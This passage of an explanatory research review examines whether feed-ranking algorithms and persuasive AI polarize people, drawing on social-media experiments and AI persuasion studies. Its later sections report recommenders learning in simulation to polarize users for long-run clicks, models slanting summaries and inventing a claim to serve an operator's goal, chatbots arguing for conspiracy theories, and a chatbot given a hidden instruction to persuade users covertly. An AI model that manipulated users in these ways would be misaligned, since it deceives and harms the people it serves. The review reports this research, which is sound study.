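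Across all five, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (−0.62 to −0.11) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (−0.34 to −0.05), but 0.32 more on X (0.17 to 0.47). Participants used the sites so little on their computers that these are changes of roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. An index of good and bad experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations (−0.062 to −0.014). Most of that drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds.

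The researchers found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about how much violence the other party supports. People did not know more about the news, even when the ranking had added news to their feeds. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The project ran for six months, but people had used the new rankings for only three to four months when they took the final survey. Just 3,739 people answered it, though dropout was about the same in every group. The software also did not move photos and videos without captions, so a silent clip of a disputed arrest, a nearly pure case of ambiguous content, would usually have kept its place in all five rankings.

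### Replacing the whole feed

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of much larger experiments. One replaced the ranked feed on both platforms with a chronological one. A second removed reshared posts from Facebook, and another cut posts there from like-minded sources by about a third. Each lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants per platform.

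Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast episode with Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, reports that none of the three changed political attitudes. The research team reported the same result in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, but stressed that the algorithms strongly affected what people saw and did on the platforms. With 20,000 people split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison has a 95% interval of about ±0.03 standard deviations. If feelings varied as much as they did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that is about one degree of the thermometer gap. These null results are therefore compatible with a small effect but not a large one.

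Switching people to a chronological feed changes several things at once. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, it substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It also showed them more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. If some of these changes make people more hostile and others make them less hostile, their effects could nearly cancel out.

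A more specific problem with the chronological-feed study is that Meta introduced 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break glass" measures, around the start of November 2020. Meta designed them to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works. The critics, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures reduced misinformation in the control group, which still had the ranked feed. Courthouse News reports that they estimated a drop of at least 24% in views of misinformation.

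This criticism applies most directly to the findings about what people saw. Some of the apparent rise in untrustworthy content under the chronological feed may have come from the ranked feed showing less of it than usual. The effect on the polarization findings is less certain. For part of the study, the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranking, and the usual ranking might have looked worse. But the experiment began in September, several weeks before the emergency measures, and the critics don't show that affective polarization would have changed without those measures.

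### Opinions moved and dislike did not

The Meta experiments could only show what happens when people leave a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions on X, where users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. About a quarter of their 4,965 participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

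People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their views on policy and current news, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

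Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing after a return to the chronological feed. After the switch, these users' chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning a ranking off may therefore undo little of its effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

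The asymmetry might explain why leaving Facebook's ranked feed didn't change people's opinions. It doesn't explain why dislike didn't change, because affective polarization on X didn't detectably change when the ranking was switched on or off. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization changed by −0.004 standard deviations when people switched the ranking on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. The published p-values imply intervals of roughly ±0.04 and ±0.03, so neither result rules out an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

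The experiment may still have moved Republicans further from Democrats on the issues, without making them dislike Democrats more. Most of the change in opinion came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure of this pattern.

Staying off a platform entirely also seems to affect opinions and feelings differently. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation reduced polarization on policy issues, but its effect on affective polarization was not statistically significant.

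For YouTube, the best experiments are shorter. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a site built to look like YouTube, with real YouTube videos. The recommendations were either politically balanced or heavily slanted. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their policy views. These results concern opinions more than dislike of the other side, and Stray and colleagues doubt that experiments on simulated platforms carry over to ordinary use.

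### What people think others feel

A feed can also change how hostile people believe others are. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a platform that lets users install custom feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, about 2,000 people each received one of three feeds at random:

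- a chronological feed
- an engagement-based feed like those on the large platforms
- a redesigned feed that reduced the influence of the few accounts that engagement-based ranking usually amplifies

The redesigned feed showed fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement-based one, even though it did not screen posts for their content. This is because the accounts it showed less often produce far more of these posts than most people do. Users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more with the redesigned feed. Northwestern University (2026) presents this as evidence that a fairly simple redesign can reduce divisive content without making the experience worse.

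People with the engagement-based feed saw 57% more political posts after the election than people with the chronological feed, and they overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. This looks like selection neglect outside the laboratory, since the posts were real but came from an unrepresentative group. Yet the same users underestimated how acceptable their network found toxic language, although they saw more of it. Brady suggests that they also saw people object to it, so the bias depends on more than how often something appears.

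People who overestimate others' hostility might become more hostile in return, but this experiment is evidence only about perceptions. Establishing that effect would take another experiment.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* compares bridging-based and engagement-based ranking more directly. In its experiment, one group of people voted on posts about six topics. The researchers used the votes to build feeds for another 1,000 people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading. The alternative rankings led to more accurate and less polarized beliefs than engagement-based ranking did. But each feed had only three posts, and the results are evidence about people's beliefs, not about how much they dislike each other.

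### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post and left the rest alone, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes nearly everything at once. But this difference doesn't quite explain the numbers.

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, the share of political tweets hostile to the other side was about a fifth higher in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. That is close to the 23% increase that made people 2.5 degrees colder toward the other side. If the two definitions of hostility are roughly equivalent, switching on X's ranking should have widened the thermometer gap by a similar amount, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues tested almost exactly that switch, and the upper end of their interval was around 0.03 standard deviations.

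The mismatch has several possible explanations. Their measure mixes dislike with party loyalty, which rarely changes in a few weeks. The ranked feed also brought in more entertainment, which may have diluted the hostility. Or people may react to a sudden increase in hostile posts and get used to it within seven weeks. This last explanation would weaken the premise, because the two-degree effect would be temporary. None of the experiments can show whether it is, because Piccardi and colleagues stopped after a week and nobody has run their treatment for longer.

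The studies also differed in exposure. Participants in the ten-day study had X open on their computers for an average of 44 minutes a day, while those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent about eight and a half minutes a day on all three sites together. Both extensions worked only in desktop browsers, and most people do most of their scrolling on phones. Someone who did half their scrolling on a phone received at most half of the treatment. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the feed on both devices would have doubled the 1.5-degree effect to about three degrees, still small beside a 40-degree gap.

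The hardest problem is that none of these experiments can detect an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose engagement-based ranking rewards politicians for insulting each other, television covers the insults, and everyone becomes five degrees colder as a result. The treatment and control groups would have cooled equally, so comparing them would show no effect.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform adopted them, because creators and politicians would have a reason to post calmer material, and less polarized users would share less of what polarizes others. This is a plausible prediction, and the evidence that people learn from likes and shares to express outrage gives it some support. But hostile accounts might instead move to another platform and take their audience with them.

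### How many years is two degrees?

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Stray and colleagues therefore describe their 1.5-degree reduction as reversing about two and a half years of increase. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect of showing people fewer hostile posts to three years of change, and the effect of showing them more to 3.6 years.

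The comparison makes small effects sound large because the annual rise is small. A change of 1.5 degrees is about 4% of the average gap, and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 48th. Stray and colleagues also cite a review of other attempts to reduce partisan dislike, mostly single sessions, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. By the same comparison, one session would reverse nine years of rising polarization. The review raised serious doubts about whether such improvements last.

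The long-run rise has persisted, whereas the X experiment measured feelings one day after it ended. The effects also may not accumulate. A ranking that lowers the gap by 1.5 degrees in four months won't necessarily lower it by another 1.5 in the next four. It may instead hold the gap at a slightly lower level for as long as it runs, and Stray and colleagues suspect they measured roughly that level.

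Polarization began rising well before social media existed, so a feed change that seems to reverse years of the increase doesn't show that feeds caused it. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2024) measured affective polarization in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States and fell in about half of the others, although people in all of them took up the internet. Feeds alone probably didn't cause most of the American increase.

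### From two degrees to catastrophe

The experiments give very little support to the most alarming version of the claim, that AI selection could push a society into political violence or the collapse of its democracy. Removing 91% of the hostile posts from people's feeds for a week made them about two degrees warmer toward the other party, and the upper end of the interval was four degrees. Unless the effect of hostile posts takes much longer than a week to wear off, they account for only a small part of the distance between the parties.

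Whether dislike leads to violence is also uncertain. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, polarization fell slightly but support for partisan violence did not (the estimate was a rise of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06). Support for violence was probably low to begin with, which left little room for a fall, but researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support violence or undemocratic behavior at all. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarization among common misperceptions.

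Averages can hide a few people who react very strongly, and political violence takes only a few people. A survey of several thousand volunteers would be unlikely to include them, or to detect them if it did. The experiments also tested rankings that companies built for engagement or that researchers built to calm people down. In the one experiment that deliberately made feeds worse, participants saw about four extra hostile posts a day, chosen at random from those that matched their attitudes. A system that aimed to divide people could learn which posts affect each person most and show many more of them.

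The effect of each additional post is unknown, so the effect of 40 posts can't be estimated from the effect of four. These researchers also didn't test ambiguous content, which is central to the claim. The closest evidence is YouGov's test of the Minneapolis videos. The videos slightly reduced disagreement between the parties, but YouGov did not measure dislike. A direct experiment would take authentic clips that the two sides describe differently, place them high in the feeds of a random half of users for several months, and compare the two groups' thermometer ratings at the end and again some weeks later.

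## AI systems that select facts to reach a goal

Language models can now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders can, at least in text conversations with paid study participants. This supports part of the fifth premise, that more capable AI strengthens the effect of selection. But the models' advantage seems to come from making more claims rather than from choosing facts better. Few experiments have tested whether the models can also divide people.

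AI could divide people as a side effect of pursuing another goal, as a means to that goal, or because its operator wants division. Division on X looks like a side effect, since the ranking favored posts likely to draw replies, and angry posts drew them. In that case, better predictions increase division only if divisive posts get more of whatever the company measures. Division would be a means if people with strong views were easier to predict or provoke, and a system kept people clicking by strengthening their views. That requires a more capable system, because it has to learn how its choices change people. An operator who wants division, such as a foreign government, would gain most directly from a better model.

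### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better if it learns more about its users or if they become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such changes can be welcome. For example, an effective collision alarm reduces the number of collisions there are to predict.

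Whether a system learns to exploit these changes depends partly on how far into the future its training counts rewards. In one of the paper's tests, a program plays a game in which cooperating lowers its current score by half a point but raises its next score by a full point. A program trained only on its current score should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it rarely did. The researchers then added an outer procedure that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this procedure, many programs learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its current score.

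X's published formula looks only one post ahead, so it does little to favor posts that change users in ways that lead to later clicks. But a company that tests several versions of its ranking for weeks and keeps the most engaging one is running something like the outer procedure. It could end up with a version that changes users even if nobody intended that.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing a type of article makes readers more interested in it, and that readers who see little that interests them visit less often. With the outer procedure, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. Runs typically ended with a single type of reader, so the audience became more uniform than divided. The procedure caused extra change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which hints that more capable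 systems are more prone to this effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated polarization more directly. Their recommender used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time, in this case clicks. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user initially clicked 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

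A recommender that showed this user only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, a recommender that showed those first would get 0.8 clicks from them and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing articles that followed, or 17.3 in total. Even if it took 16 right-wing articles, the total would still be slightly more than 12. A system that considered only the next click would never start with a right-wing article, because the user would have a 10% chance of clicking on it, compared with 40% for a left-wing one.

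The recommender learned this strategy in training. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify what they liked, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It exploited the rule with every type of user except centrists.

This shows that a recommender trained on long-run clicks can learn to polarize its users if polarizing them increases those clicks. It doesn't show whether polarizing real users would do so, because the researchers wrote the polarization rule themselves. They cite studies in which exposure to the other side's posts hardened people's views, but the experiments by Guess and Coppock described earlier found that opposing evidence rarely backfires. A stream of the other side's most insulting posts might harden views more than evidence does.

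*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes a way to check for this before release. The method predicts how a recommender would change its users' preferences and compares the result with changes that the designers consider safe. In simulations, recommenders penalized for unwanted changes produced changes much closer to the safe ones. But the method needs a model of how people choose, and designers can't directly check that model against people's true preferences.

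All these results come from simulated users, and none shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people to get more clicks from them later. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook and other large platforms had begun using reinforcement learning, so this is at least possible. The nearest evidence from a live platform is a large randomized experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A temporary campaign for a social good changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. But the recommender was adapting to a change that the campaign had started.

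Better evidence is hard to get. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations depend on their assumptions, and that experiments on real platforms are usually short and subject to the platforms' policies.

### A test with six true facts

An operator can put a desired outcome in a language model's instructions. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how this changes a model's account of a fixed set of facts. Their test has 160 scenarios in eight areas, including finance, health care and media. In each, somebody faces a decision that an institution would like to influence. The model receives six facts, three that favor the institution's goal and three that go against it. The facts are invented but count as true within the scenario.

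Twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, summarized every scenario twice, once under each of two prompts. One was a neutral request for a concise summary to help with the decision. The other gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrollment specialist whose program aims to get more families to join a health plan, but did not tell it to mislead anyone.

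The researchers scored each summary on five measures and subtracted the neutral summary's score from the goal-directed summary's, so a difference of zero means the goal made no difference to the score. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek v4 with reasoning turned on, which had the highest average of the twelve.

| Measure | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.002 | A net change of one fact across all 160 summaries |
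| Emphasis | 0.068 | If favorable and adverse facts had shared the text equally, favorable ones would now get about 53% of it |
| Ordering | 0.171 | Favorable facts came before adverse ones about 17 percentage points more often |
| Specificity | 0.026 | The summaries lost about 2.6 percentage points more of the supplied numbers |
| Framing | 0.305 | The same as about 30 in every 100 mentions of a fact changing from neutral to favorable wording |

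The other models showed a similar pattern. All twelve used significantly more favorable wording, by 0.20 on average, and eleven put favorable facts significantly earlier. The models rarely omitted facts. Summaries written with a goal still included 98.5% of the adverse facts on average, compared with 99.6% for those written without one.

In one scenario, a family is considering a health plan that caps the family's out-of-pocket costs at $8,900 a year. The neutral summary called this limit high, whereas the goal-directed summary said it was "just $8,900". The goal-directed summary also described the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net", and said that this kept premiums low. The model made up the claim about premiums, which none of the supplied facts mentioned. This may be because only the neutral prompt told models to use nothing but the supplied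 facts.

A small language model scored the wording, and its scores matched the researchers' own in 79 of 100 cases. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which prompt had produced each summary. In 56% of their judgments on the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked the goal-directed summary as giving a better impression than the facts justified, compared with 14% for the pairs with the lowest scores.

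JANUS provides little evidence that more capable models distort more. The larger of two Llama models had a lower average distortion score than the smaller one, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Mini. Turning on reasoning raised the score of one Qwen model and lowered that of another. None of the twelve models tested is among today's strongest. The subject of the scenario seemed to matter more than the model's capability. Some of the largest distortions occurred in media scenarios, and there were almost none in legal ones.

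The near absence of omissions offers limited reassurance, because a short summary has room for all six facts and the model can pursue its goal without dropping any. A system that picks 20 posts from a million has to leave out nearly all of them, and its whole task is choosing which to keep. JANUS shows how models treat facts they are given, but not how well they can search for the ones that best serve a goal.

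A closer test would have a model choose ten items from a thousand true ones, and compare its choices with those of a skilled editor given the same goal. Readers of each selection could then estimate how common the events were, or rate the people involved. In the earlier calculation, better prediction usually helped more than a larger pool of items, so a model that judged readers' reactions well could have a large advantage. The experiments that used language models to rerank feeds show that models can already score large numbers of posts.

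### Why AI persuades people

Experiments have tested how persuasive models are when they can choose their own facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and telling it to appeal to people's moral values moved them less than that.

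Models tended to be more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive usually also made their claims less accurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of the increased persuasiveness rather than a cause of it. When researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive.

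Among models given the same final training, ten times as much computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. So a model's training can matter more than its size. Telling models about the person they were talking to added less than half a point, which weighs against the idea that AI's main advantage is tailoring its arguments to each individual.

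One of the training methods worked like a ranking system: a second model scored 12 or 20 possible replies by how persuasive it predicted they would be, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. If so, a good predictor needs varied material, and a social network has far more of it than a chatbot drafting 20 versions of one reply.

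More recent models persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found this in two survey experiments with about 19,000 people and seven models. Claude models persuaded people most and Grok least.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it raised more money for a charity than canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for that charity.

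The researchers also limited the AI's replies to about human length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had been practicing against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The coached debaters had increased theirs by about 1.6, or 54%, to four or five. The AI made more than twice as many claims for the same effect, which suggests that it didn't choose them any better than the debaters did. When the AI could write freely, it averaged 37 claims, more than viewers scrolling through a feed will read. An advantage that depends on volume may not carry over to a 20-second clip and its caption.

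The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with true claims

Unlike these studies, one experiment limited the model to true claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

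When the model was free to lie, arguing for a theory raised people's belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase was 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of these conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14 points on average. In the conversations where it followed the instruction, the increase was 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

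This is the best evidence here that AI can mislead people with mostly true claims. A fact-checking model rated 6% of the claims false despite the instruction, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations where claims were most accurate. According to the paper, the AI that talked to participants picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

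When the AI had been free to lie, a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims more than reversed the effect. If every claim were true, there would be less to correct, and the second conversation would have to supply the missing context instead.

The experiment also shows that developers can limit what operators do with their models. In a later round with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for it and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 is a capable model, so greater capability doesn't have to make a system more likely to mislead.

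### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all these studies, people had agreed to discuss a political topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

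| | Change in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. Overall, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen it because it would come up more naturally than most political issues. Only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

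The small effect is only partly explained by how rarely the chatbot made its argument. Among people who heard the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation about the policy. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views changed no more.

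Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might change more minds at first but lose more users.

These results weaken the premise for chatbots, which mostly can't bring in facts about a subject until the user raises it. A feed fills every slot with something the user did not ask for, and a clip of a protest between two cooking videos looks normal. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about recommenders, which have hundreds of chances a day to select content.

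### Persuading people is not the same as dividing them

The chatbot in the basic income experiment argued against each user's own view, which tends to bring opposing sides closer. Suppose Ana rates her support for restricting protests near public buildings at 70 out of 100, and Ben rates his at 30. A chatbot that moves each of them 10 points against their own view cuts the gap from 40 points to 20. A chatbot that argues for the same position with everyone, like the AI in the comparison with debaters, pushes both in the same direction and may leave the gap about the same. To widen the gap, a chatbot would have to move Ana up and Ben down.

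*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a related experiment in which researchers told an AI either to weaken or to strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that AI could make them more confident. This is evidence against chatbots hardening each side's existing opinions, though being confident in a view is different from disliking people who reject it.

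Other findings point toward less division. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots softened voters' views of the candidate they opposed, for example by persuading Trump supporters to see Kamala Harris more favorably. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people felt less animosity toward the other side when they thought a message came from AI than when they thought a person had written it. None of these researchers tested an AI instructed to cause hostility, so the results show what persuasive AI can do when people use it for other purposes.

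The conspiracy experiments come closer to measuring division, although the researchers did not design them for it. Conversations with a model pushed people who started out equally unsure in opposite directions. The two groups ended up about 25 points apart when the model was free to lie, and about 16 points apart when it was told to use only true claims. So a model can create a sizable factual disagreement between similar people from mostly true material. But about 11 of those 16 points came from people moving away from theories that were usually false, and the researchers did not ask either group how they felt about people who disagreed with them.

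An operator who wanted to divide people might do better with a ranking system than with a chatbot. The tools already exist. A classifier used to find and demote hostile posts can also be used to promote them, and Piccardi and colleagues used one for both purposes.

The same is true of the bridging method in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Ranking by the lower of the two parties' scores put the post about the agreed route ahead of the one calling the steward a thug. Ranking by the difference between the scores would put the insult first, because its scores differ by 4 and the other post's by 0. Better predictions would improve both rankings equally, so whether more capable AI divides people more depends heavily on which ranking an operator chooses. The audits of X found no sign that its ranking used a difference score like this one.

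### Warning people about selective arguments

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a short warning helps protect people against persuasive chatbots. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can make mistakes, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information "in a biased or selective way". In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

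Across the two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to do much less. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which the label did not make policy messages less persuasive, although most people believed the label.

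The reduction is about as large as the one Enke got from a one-line hint about missing numbers. The warning and the hint may both work by making people think about what they haven't seen. But Orchinik and Rand's warning also mentioned mistakes and manipulation, so the reminder about selection may not have caused the reduction. The experiments also didn't test whether the warning made people resist accurate, balanced arguments just as much. Participants read the warning once, right before a conversation they knew was with an AI, whereas people scrolling through a feed would have to remember it at every clip.

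## Authentic and fabricated content compared

The claim that AI could divide people *mainly* with real material depends on the sixth premise, that selecting real content has a larger effect than fabricating it. The best evidence comes from Facebook in early 2021, where misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged seem to have discouraged far more people from getting vaccinated than flagged falsehoods did. Nobody has made the same comparison for dislike between political groups, and cheap AI video has since made fabrication much easier.

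### Effect per view times views

The total effect of a story is the average effect of one view multiplied by the number of views. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated both for 13,206 widely viewed Facebook links about COVID-19 vaccines, from the first three months of the American vaccine rollout. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they did it:

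1. They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories, some mainstream and some known to be false, and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. Only one quality reliably predicted the effect on intentions, which was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.
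3. The researchers used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 links.
4. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the users who had viewed the link.

The links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, were of links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, false claims such as microchips in vaccines lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so the flagged links received about 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, they would have lowered intentions by an average of about 0.06 points, close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05.

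Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did less harm per view than flagged ones, but people viewed them hundreds of millions of times. The researchers estimate that the unflagged stories lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged stories did.

The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which added that health officials were investigating why. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 0.2 points, this story did as much harm as all the flagged links combined. The article reported that the cause of death was not yet known, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the story. The headline was hardly ambiguous, and it was authentic but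 misleading, like the heart-drug headline described earlier.

In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen says the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### How far to trust the factor of 46

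Fact-checkers can review only a small share of what people post, so unflagged links may still be false. Sites the researchers classed as low-credibility received 5.1% of all views, or about 138 million, which is 16 times as many as the flagged links received. If every one of those views was of a false story that did as much harm as a typical false claim, falsehoods would account for about 0.9 points and everything else for about 1.4. Under that extreme assumption, the factor of 46 would shrink to about 1.5.

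Facebook also reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so flagged links were rare partly because of moderation. The ratio from 2021 reflects that moderation, but Meta ended its American fact-checking program in 2025.

The estimates also depend on predictions from 130 headlines and assume that a headline works the same way in a feed as in a survey. The study covered links, not the videos and photos that people post directly. Its main result, a drop of 2.28 points among 233 million users, would be about 5.3 million people, but not everyone acts on their intentions. The researchers' rough estimate is more cautious, at as many as 3 million more Americans who might have been vaccinated.

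The biggest limitation for the claim is that the outcome is vaccination rather than political division. A scary headline about vaccines pushes everyone who believes it in the same direction. It widens the vaccination gap between two political sides only if one side sees it more often or believes it more readily, and even that wouldn't necessarily change how the two sides feel about each other.

### How much misleading content is real

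Counts of fact-checked content cover more topics than the vaccine study, but they measure how common each kind of content is rather than its effect. For *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a project led by Google, 83 trained raters classified claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. About 80% of recent claims relied on a picture, video or recording.

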